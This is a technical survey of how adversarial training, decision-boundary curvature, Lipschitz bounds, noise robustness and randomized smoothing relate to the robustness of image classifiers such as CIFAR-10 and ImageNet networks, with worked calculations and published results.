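# Robust training, decision boundaries and clusters in image classifiers

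## How a classifier divides up images, and what robust training changes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are now neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but a small, carefully computed change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them answer wrongly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to two groups. Battista Biggio's group used such changes to evade support vector machines and neural networks in 2013, and Christian Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep image classifiers soon after. Szegedy's group named the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the computed change is called an adversarial perturbation.

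Robust training is any training meant to keep a network's output stable when its input changes slightly. The main kind, adversarial training, trains the network on altered images. It helps a good deal, but the reason is less settled. Writers often conflate three claims: that robust networks have flatter boundaries between classes, that they gather images into better-separated groups, and that this grouping is why they tolerate small changes. A network could have flatter boundaries without better-separated groups, and such groups could form without making it more tolerant, so each claim needs its own evidence.

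### Pixel space and feature space

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. With each number scaled to between 0 and 1, the image is a single point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space, and changing the image moves the point.

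Researchers measure the move in two ways. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one value. The two measures can rank the same pair of moves in opposite order. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.03, while switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both measures. A tolerance stated in one measure therefore does not carry over directly to the other.

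A classifier assigns a label to every point in pixel space, including the vast majority that look like static. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe it as dividing the whole space into labelled regions, which meet at the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs x where the network gives both classes the same score, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). This formula also includes ties between lower-scoring classes, but only a tie for the highest score changes the label. An image's boundary distance is the length of the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. For a correctly classified image, this is in effect the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

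An image classifier computes its answer in layers. Each layer typically applies a linear operation to the numbers it receives and then a simple non-linear one, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer is usually purely linear, so the network can be naturally split into two parts. The first is a feature map φ, which turns an image x into a list of internal activations z = φ(x). The second gives each class i the score wᵢ·z + bᵢ and picks the class with the highest score. The activations z are the image's features, and the space that contains them is feature space.

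A decision boundary is flat in feature space but can bend in pixel space. In feature space, classes i and j tie where (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0, which is the equation of a plane in every network of this design, however it was trained. In pixel space, the boundary consists of all the images that φ maps onto that plane. Any bending comes from the feature map φ, which stretches some directions and squeezes others.

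Clusters are groups of points that lie nearer to each other than to other groups, and researchers can look for them in either space. For example, *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) averages the features of all images in a class to get a class centre, then compares the distances between centres.

### The adversarial training objective

Standard training adjusts the network's weights θ, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to lower the average loss on unaltered images. The loss grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. An image can have a tiny loss and still lie very close to the boundary, because its loss doesn't depend on how the network classifies nearby images.

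Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the goal with a nested one:

minimise over θ: the average over labelled images (x, y) of [ the maximum over changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging change within the limit ε. The trainer solves the outer minimum, choosing weights for which even that change does little damage.

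In each training step on CIFAR-10, the program took a batch of images and shifted every pixel value by a random amount within the limit, which was 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. It then altered the images seven more times. Each time, it worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moved the value by 2 in that direction, and pulled back any value that was more than 8 from the original. Then it updated the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and the next step began with a fresh attack on the new weights.

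The evidence that this solves the nested problem is partly experimental. A classical theorem of Danskin says that, for smooth functions, the weight update computed at the true inner maximum lowers the outer objective. But networks with ReLUs are not smooth in the required sense, and seven moves find only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so this kind of attack is unlikely to find a much worse change, though one could still exist. Brau and colleagues point out that when an attack falls short of the maximum, training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so the method comes with no guarantee. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under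 the strongest attack they tried within a stated size limit. The best CIFAR-10 figure that Brau and colleagues cite is 74%.

The objective in robust training is only to keep the loss low throughout a small box around each training image. It has no term for curvature or clusters. If flatter boundaries or tighter clusters appear, they are either by-products or the means by which the network keeps the loss low, and we cannot determine which from the objective alone.

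### Three meanings of a "smooth" boundary

People often say that robust training makes the boundary smoother. "Smooth" can mean that the boundary is flat, that the network's output changes gradually across it, or that the boundary is simple as a whole, and a network can have any one of these properties without the others.

Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the decision boundary bends towards the image, negative where it bends away, and zero where it is flat. In 3,072 dimensions, a boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the boundary, so the boundary can bend towards the image in one direction and away in another. These bends can cancel, so the mean curvature may be near zero even where the boundary isn't flat. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so at a fine enough scale its boundary consists of flat facets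 that meet at creases, and its curvature describes the shape at a coarser scale.

A boundary can be flat and still lie close to an image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that how easily a classifier can be fooled at an image depends on the distance to the boundary, not its shape, though in neural networks the strongly curved directions tend to be the vulnerable ones. Distance also partly limits shape. If the nearest boundary point lies at distance d, no boundary enters the ball of radius d around the image, so at that point the boundary cannot wrap around the image more tightly than the ball does. Its curvature there is therefore at most 1/d, although there is no such limit on negative curvature. Moving the nearest boundary point from distance 0.5 to 2 lowers the limit from 2 to 0.5, so some loss of positive curvature could follow from added distance alone.

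A classifier's output can change gradually or abruptly across a decision boundary. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) draw a line from a training image to an adversarial example made from it, and measure the length of line over which the gap between the two classes' probabilities stays between two chosen levels. The average length is the boundary thickness. With levels 0 and 0.75, as in their main experiments, a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w has thickness ln 7 / ‖w‖, or about 1.95 / ‖w‖. Doubling w and the bias halves the thickness, but the boundary, the label of every input and the smallest change that can fool the classifier all stay the same. Thickness therefore cannot by itself be what makes a classifier tolerant. It can still be a useful sign of tolerance. In networks of several designs trained on CIFAR-10,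 Yang and colleagues found that those whose training gave thicker boundaries also coped better with noise, blur and other common corruptions.

Simplicity is a property of the whole boundary, and there is no agreed way to measure it. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) proposes counting the boundary's flat pieces. Another approach is to identify which family of functions can classify inputs robustly, as *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) does with an artificial problem. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s, and each entry matches the label, itself +1 or −1, with probability 0.51. With 100,000 entries, about 51,000 match and 49,000 do not, so adding up the entries gives the right answer by a margin of about 2,000. Random changes of size 0.1 to each entry mostly cancel, but an attacker who shifts every entry by 0.1 against the label moves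 the total by 10,000 and flips the answer. The paper proves that every linear classifier has some such weakness. A non-linear classifier can avoid it by rounding each entry to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding, which makes it slightly more complicated than the linear one.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) raises an objection to that last point. A boundary may look intricate only because of the coordinates used to draw it. The robust boundary need not be more complex by standard statistical measures such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

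Because there are three meanings, findings that seem to conflict may be compatible. Mądry and colleagues sketch a robust boundary as more complicated than a standard one, because it has to weave between boxes instead of points, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. The sketch shows the whole boundary, whereas the flattening was measured close to individual images. Descriptions of standard networks' boundaries also conflict. Yang and colleagues call them simple and thin, while *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* calls them overly complicated. Experiments on robust training disagree partly because they measure different things under the same name.

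### From feature distance to tolerance

For clusters to explain tolerance, distances in feature space must have some bearing on distances in pixel space. The link is the Lipschitz constant L of the feature map, the largest factor by which φ stretches the distance between any two inputs. By definition, a pixel change δ moves the features by at most L times its length:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

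Suppose the features of x lie at distance d from the nearest boundary plane that separates their class from another. A change of length t moves them by no more than L·t. As long as L·t is less than d, they cannot reach the plane, and the answer stays the same. The answer is therefore safe for every change with

t < d / L

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives this rule in terms of scores, where d is the correct class's score minus a rival's score, all divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for other measures of length.

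Suppose two clusters have centres 10 apart in feature space, with the boundary plane midway between them. One image's features lie 2 from their own centre, on the line towards the other, so they are 3 from the plane. If L = 5, no pixel change shorter than 3 / 5 = 0.6 can alter the classifier's answer. Moving the image's features to the centre would raise that limit to 5 / 5 = 1.0, provided L did not grow.

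Multiplying every feature by 2 puts the centres 20 apart and the image 6 from the plane, and a plot of the features would show a gap twice as wide. But the map also stretches every pixel change twice as much, so L = 10, and 6 / 10 is again 0.6. Halving the weights of the last layer to compensate gives exactly the same scores as before on every image, so the separation between clusters matters only relative to how much the map stretches pixel changes.

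Brau and colleagues show the same thing with scores instead of features. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but a pixel change of length about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A second network, built so that its scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1, was guaranteed to keep its prediction under any pixel change shorter than about 0.24. This guaranteed distance is the lead divided by √2·L, where L is the Lipschitz constant and the √2 enters because one score can fall while the other rises. The second network's lead must therefore have been about 0.34, a thirtieth of the first network's, even though its guaranteed distance was more than three times the change that erased the first network's lead.

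The rule gives only a lower limit on the distance to the boundary, so a small d / L does not prove that the boundary is near. The true distance may be far larger, because the map need not stretch by the full factor L near a given image or in the direction of the boundary. For a network with no special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the L they could compute was about 40 times the steepest slope they found. With the other gaps they estimated, the smallest change that fooled the network was about 80 times the guaranteed distance.

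A wider gap between clusters is therefore weak evidence that a classifier tolerates pixel changes, unless someone also measures how far those changes move the features. Bai and colleagues divide the distances from each class centre by the largest of them, which removes the effect of doubling every feature, but the result still doesn't measure L. Lowering L as far as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because at L = 0 every image has the same features. No pixel change can then alter the classifier's answer, but every image gets the same label.

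## Why networks withstand random pixel noise but not small chosen changes

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a pixel change can alter a network's output in the worst direction, and random pixel noise hardly ever points in that direction. A photograph often keeps its label after noise has made it visibly grainy, while a computed change less than a twentieth the length of that noise can alter the label. Most of this gap comes from the number of dimensions rather than anything peculiar to neural networks, and it would appear even with a perfectly flat decision boundary.

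### Noise against a flat boundary

Suppose the nearest decision boundary is a plane at distance r from an image. Pixel noise adds an independent Gaussian value, with standard deviation σ, to each of the image's d numbers (d here is the number of dimensions, 3,072 for CIFAR-10). Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry the image across. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so that part is a single Gaussian value with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The image crosses when this value exceeds r, which gives

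chance of error = Φ(−r / σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The length of the noise does depend on the number of dimensions. It is close to σ√d, because the squares of d independent values add up. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with σ = 0.1. This noise has a length of about 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions, compared with only about 0.17 in three. If the noise causes errors 1% of the time in 3,072 dimensions, r / σ must be 2.33, so the boundary is only 0.23 away. The noise is more than 20 times as long as that distance, but almost all of it is parallel to the plane.

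Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, instead measured how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. A random step of length 1 moves the image only about 1/√d towards the plane, so it must typically travel about √d · r, which for CIFAR-10 is about 55 times the boundary distance r. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling, up to constants, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

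Fawzi and colleagues then let an attacker choose the best combination of m random directions, and the distance fell to about √(d/m) · r. An attacker with 31 such directions, about 1% of the 3,072 dimensions, can fool the network with a change only about 10 times as long as the shortest one that works.

### What curvature adds

Noise reaches a boundary more easily if the boundary bends towards the image. At a sideways distance s from the nearest boundary point, a boundary with curvature κ has moved about ½κs² towards the image. The sideways part of the noise has a squared length close to σ²(d − 1), so the noise meets the boundary roughly as if it were a plane at distance

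r − ½σ²(d − 1)κ

where κ is the mean curvature.

If r = 0.2, σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01 (the curvature of a sphere of radius 100), the bend shortens the effective distance by ½ × 0.0025 × 3,071 × 0.01 ≈ 0.038. The ratio r / σ falls from 4 to about 3.2, and the chance of error rises from about 3 in 100,000 to 6 in 10,000. If κ = −0.01 instead, the ratio rises to about 4.8 and the chance of error falls to about 1 in a million. Such a slight bend has a large effect because it acts in 3,071 directions at once.

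The formula is only an illustration. It assumes that the boundary keeps the same bend out to where the noise lands, 14 times further away than the nearest boundary point in this example, and that many directions share the bending. If only a few do, the shift varies a lot from one noise sample to the next, and the average shift is a poor guide. A noise error close to Φ(−r / σ) is also compatible with a boundary that bends strongly both ways, because opposite bends cancel in the mean.

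Fawzi and colleagues proved, under stricter conditions, that the √(d/m) rule holds up to constant factors if the boundary between two classes has low enough curvature. They measure curvature at the boundary's tightest bend by finding the largest ball that fits against each point on either side, then dividing 1 by the radius of the smallest of these balls. If an attacker controls a tenth of CIFAR-10's dimensions, that radius must be about 60 times the distance to the boundary for the theorem to guarantee the rule with at least 80% probability. The curvature condition is far stricter for a single random direction. The rule can also hold for boundaries that don't meet the curvature condition.

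### Tests on trained networks

The networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested behaved much as if their decision boundaries were flat. Two were small networks, for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and two were larger ones for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 1,000 images per network, the researchers compared the smallest fooling change within a random subspace with the smallest one overall, and divided the ratio by √(d/m). A flat boundary gives a value close to 1. The averages ran from 1.00 to 1.10, even when the subspace had only a hundredth of the dimensions. In a looser demonstration, they restricted the change to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. A mixture too faint to see made a network label the picture "pineapple".

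Ford and colleagues checked the error formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an iterated attack to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. The measured distance was close to this for most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, whether the networks had standard training or were trained on noise.

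The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the flat-boundary formula. Its errors were further away than its noise tolerance implied. This could happen if the boundary bends towards the image, or if several boundaries lie at similar distances, because each adds to the noise error without bringing the nearest one closer. The attack may also have missed the nearest error. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the curvature directly.

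Such predictions are limited because the rate of errors towards one class does not show how near another class is. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be about 0.25 away. An attack aimed at that class found an error at a distance of 0.19, but an attack free to end in any class found one at 0.024, where the network labelled the picture "indri", a kind of lemur.

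A 1% error rate also doesn't logically require an error near the original image. A network could be right everywhere within a distance of 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond that. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length close to 5.5 and exceeds 5.7 about 1% of the time, so this network would have an error rate of about 1% even though its nearest error is 5.7 away.

For the noisy copies, however, Ford and colleagues obtain a firm result from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. At σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that distance is again 0.23. Errors under noise therefore imply that noisy images have small adversarial perturbations. For clean images, researchers have only observed this link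 in the networks they tested.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how often random changes to an image fool a network when an attack on the same image succeeds. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and attacked each image by moving it along the gradient of the loss until its label changed. For the typical pair, this worked on about 90% of test images. They then made 2,000 random changes to each of those images. When the changes were up to twice as long as the attack, at least one of the 2,000 succeeded on 0.17% of images. This rose to 2.6% for changes up to five times as long, and 41% for changes up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, with two ready-made networks, changes up to ten times as long succeeded on 2.5% and 1.4% of images.

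They also proved that, for a flat boundary at distance ε, a random change drawn from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

which shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The CIFAR-10 results fit the direction of this bound but not its size. With δ ten times ε, the bound is about 1 in 10 million per change, or 1 in 5,000 for all 2,000 changes together, far below the 41% they observed. The likeliest reason is that their attack follows a single direction and so overestimates the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 1.6 times shorter, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate. Bending towards the image would also raise it.

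A small gap between the images and the decision boundary is enough to keep random testing from revealing that small chosen changes can fool a classifier. Sutton and colleagues show this with two artificial classes, each filling half of a ball, with the flat faces towards each other. In high dimensions, nearly all the points lie close to the flat faces. If the faces touch, points lie so near the boundary that random changes of a fixed length keep causing errors however many dimensions there are. If a fixed gap separates the faces, the chance that a random change causes an error falls towards zero as dimensions are added, but a chosen change only slightly longer than half the gap can still fool the classifier at most points.

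### Accuracy in noise under different kinds of training

Since noise tolerance and boundary distance are linked, adversarial training should help with noise as well as attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it does. Ford and colleagues compared a standard network, an adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues, and two networks trained on noisy images. For each noisy training image, they drew σ at random between 0 and an upper limit. They tested all four networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images corrupted in many ways at five levels of severity. Its noise types include shot noise, which resembles the grain in low-light photographs, speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels, and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixel values to their maximum or minimum.

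| Training | Shot noise | Speckle noise | Impulse noise | All corruptions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.3% | 62.8% | 53.3% | 76.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 80.9% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 74.7% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on every type of noise, but training on moderate noise raised it more. For Gaussian noise on ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found that training on noise with σ up to 0.4 raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare. On the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%, because the compression leaves faint traces that cause the network to make errors.

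The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of corruption. At the most severe loss of contrast, the standard CIFAR-10 network was right on 85.7% of images, the adversarially trained one on 55.3%, and the one trained on noise with σ up to 0.1 on 19.4%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially under fog and low contrast.

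Part of this disagreement comes from the size of the attacks used in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained the same kind of network with different limits on attack size and averaged its accuracy over 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10. Standard training gave about 74.5%. Adversarial training with the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but with a limit of 1/255 it gave 82.7%. The larger limit also lowers accuracy on clean images, and that loss carries over to corrupted ones. The network with the highest robust accuracy is therefore not necessarily the most accurate on corrupted images.

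More recent results still mix noise with other corruptions. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports higher accuracy than rival adversarial training methods at all five severities of CIFAR-10-C, but the figures are averages over 19 corruptions, so they do not reveal how much of the gain comes from Gaussian noise.

The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks can also fail. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for the standard network. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and the network appears to have learned to round each pixel to one of the two. Rounding removes small changes, but noise that pushes a pixel past the threshold can flip it completely.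 The network's decision boundary is therefore far from flat, and the formula for flat boundaries doesn't apply.

### Whether training on noise protects against attacks

Noise training gives some protection against attacks, but less than adversarial training does. In tests by Ford and colleagues, both methods let networks tolerate more noise and increased the distance to the nearest error. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

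The formula for a flat boundary suggests why the protection is modest. At σ = 0.1, cutting an image's error rate from 10% to 1% moves the boundary from 0.13 to 0.23 away from the image. Cutting it to 0.1% moves the boundary only to 0.31. Each tenfold reduction in errors adds less distance than the one before, and the rarer errors are harder to find in training. Ford and colleagues calculate that keeping a flat boundary 5 away would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ even in very heavy noise with σ = 0.6.

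Networks do not get near such error rates on new images. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15, it correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. More data might narrow that gap. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task to approximate training on unlimited data, and found that training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of adversarial errors. With ordinary CIFAR-10 data, however, Sutton and colleagues found that training on even large random changes greatly lowered the networks' accuracy without significantly reducing their weakness to attack.

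Training with a fixed noise level σ also works less well close to the original image. In high dimensions almost all the noise has nearly the same length, so the training examples lie on a thin shell around each image. At σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the shell has a radius of about 2.8. Kireev and colleagues trained a network only on such noisy images, then measured its loss at other noise levels. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and rose for images with either less or more noise. Adding noise to only half of each training batch, at σ = 0.1, removed the problem and raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. They report 83.4% for adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem, because the attacker can choose any point within the limit.

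Accuracy in noise is still a useful check on claims of robustness, and measuring it requires no attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that others had already shown not to work. These defences had defeated standard attacks only by depriving them of a useful gradient, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a network that does worse in noise can still resist small attacks, as the MNIST network did.

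### Randomized smoothing

Noise tolerance can give a guarantee against every small change if the classifier's answer is itself an average over noise. Randomized smoothing makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on each, and returns the most common label. The ordinary network is the base classifier, and the procedure as a whole is the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can move before the smoothed classifier's answer could change. If the winning class receives a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the answer is constant within an ℓ2 distance of

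R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With two classes this reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two classes uses the flat boundary again, this time as the worst case. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the winning class may lose votes. Among all base classifiers that give this class a share p_A before the shift, the class loses the most votes when the boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. Its share after the shift is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

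For example, if σ = 0.25 and the winning class gets 97.7% of the votes in a two-class problem, then Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and the guaranteed radius is 0.5. The base classifier may still misclassify a point only 0.01 away from the input, but this changes the smoothed answer only if the misclassified region around that point contains enough of the noisy samples to change the vote.

The base classifier must be accurate in heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images, and on 49% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Noise at this σ has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times that radius. For a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1, which lowered accuracy to 44%, and the classifier was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 3 on 12% of images.

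Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true share could be slightly below 100%, so the number of copies limits the largest radius they can certify to about 3.8σ.

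Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind need exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows, because random changes so rarely cause an error. The objection is sound against using random noise to search an ordinary network for adversarial perturbations, but smoothing doesn't have to find the base classifier's rare errors, since it guarantees only the result of the vote. Their calculation also holds the total length of the noise fixed as dimensions are added, so the noise in each pixel value gets weaker. Cohen and colleagues hold σ fixed instead, which makes the chance of crossing a flat boundary at a given distance the same in any number of dimensions.

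Smoothing also fits the Lipschitz rule. Cohen and colleagues point to later proofs that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With two classes, this quantity is zero at the boundary, so dividing its value at the image by 1/σ gives the guaranteed radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The guarantee depends only on the votes and not on clusters, although a base classifier that handles noise well may group its features tightly.

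Adversarial training can also improve the base classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that combined adversarial training with Gaussian smoothing and obtained the largest guaranteed ℓ2 distances at the time.

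## Measuring the boundary before and after adversarial training

Adversarial training could make a network more tolerant by moving its decision boundary away from images, by flattening the boundary, or both. Telling these effects apart requires comparing networks that differ only in their training. A 2018 study measured the boundary indirectly, through the loss, and Paiton and colleagues later measured it directly.

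### How the loss bends around an image

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, that had already been trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. They trained it on adversarial examples for another 20 passes through the data and compared the network before and after. Starting from trained weights helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training a network from scratch.

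They measured the Hessian of the loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss gradient changes as the image moves. For CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the amount of bending along one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. Along a direction with eigenvalue zero, the loss rises or falls at a constant rate. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, the exact second derivatives of its scores are zero almost everywhere, so the researchers instead compared gradients at two points a short distance h apart:

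Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

where ℓ is the loss, H its Hessian and z a direction of length 1.

The original network had a few large eigenvalues and thousands close to zero, averaged over 100 test images. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples made the large ones much smaller. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that in later networks robust training improved curvature, relative to the size of the gradient, by a factor of more than 1,000.

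With the flatter loss, extra gradient steps made attacks only slightly stronger. When pixels could change by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, a single-step attack reduced the original network's accuracy to 38.0%, and a 20-step attack reduced it to 0.2%. After fine-tuning, the same attacks reduced accuracy to 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points close to the worst change, so the other 19 steps add little.

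A simple calculation connects bending to boundary distance. Suppose the classifier errs once the loss has risen by c, the gradient at the image has length ‖g‖, and the largest eigenvalue is ν. If the loss is close to quadratic near the image, the boundary distance is at least

(‖g‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the lower bound is nearly 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.2 when ν = 40. The paper also proves an upper bound of the same form, which uses only the gradient's component along the most curved direction. The two bounds are equal if the gradient points exactly in this direction. The average cosine of the angle between the gradient and this direction was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

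These bounds show the effect of curvature when everything else is fixed, but training changes other properties too. A gentler slope also puts the boundary further away, so if training reduces both curvature and slope, either change could explain the network's tolerance.

### Flattening the loss first

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then reversed the experiment. Instead of training for robustness and looking for flatness, they trained for flatness and tested robustness. Their method, CURE (for curvature regularisation), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on unaltered images:

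‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is the vector of signs of the gradient's entries, scaled to length 1. The penalty is large if the gradient changes a lot over a short step along z. Curvature tends to be strong in this direction, and checking it alone takes much less computation than checking all 3,072 directions. Each penalty takes two gradient computations, whereas a strong attack in adversarial training takes about ten.

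The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The third column gives robust accuracy under the 20-step attack in the 2018 paper. The last column gives results from AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that other researchers ran later.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | – |
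| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | – |
| WideResNet-28×10, standard | 94.6% | 0.0% | – |
| WideResNet-28×10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| WideResNet, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 44.0% |

CURE raised robust accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, from 0.9% to 28.4% at a limit of 12 on the same scale. The published figure for adversarial training is 33%.

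The CURE result is stronger evidence than a correlation that flatness contributes to robustness. Adversarial training produces both, so flatness might be a by-product of whatever else that training does. CURE imposes flatness without training the network to classify attacked images correctly. If flatness were only a by-product, robust accuracy should have stayed near zero, but the two networks reached 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the drop in curvature drives the gain in robustness, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues agree in their review that it seems to be more than a by-product.

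The experiment supports the slightly narrower claim that a penalty designed to flatten the loss is enough to produce much of the robustness. The penalty also falls if the gradients at both points get smaller, so CURE may reduce the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* shows that the two are closely tied. A penalty on gradient size alone gave 51.58% robust accuracy, against 56.16% for adversarial training, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The network trained with this penalty was slightly flatter than the adversarially trained one, even though it was less robust.

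A stricter version of the flatness penalty does better. *SOAR* (2020) describes local linearity regularisation, a 2019 method that penalises the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation near an image. Under AutoAttack, a network trained this way had 52.8% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the adversarially trained WideResNet in the table. The networks may differ in other ways, so these figures don't show which method is better. Local linearity regularisation searches around each image for the largest gap, which makes it closer to adversarial training than CURE is.

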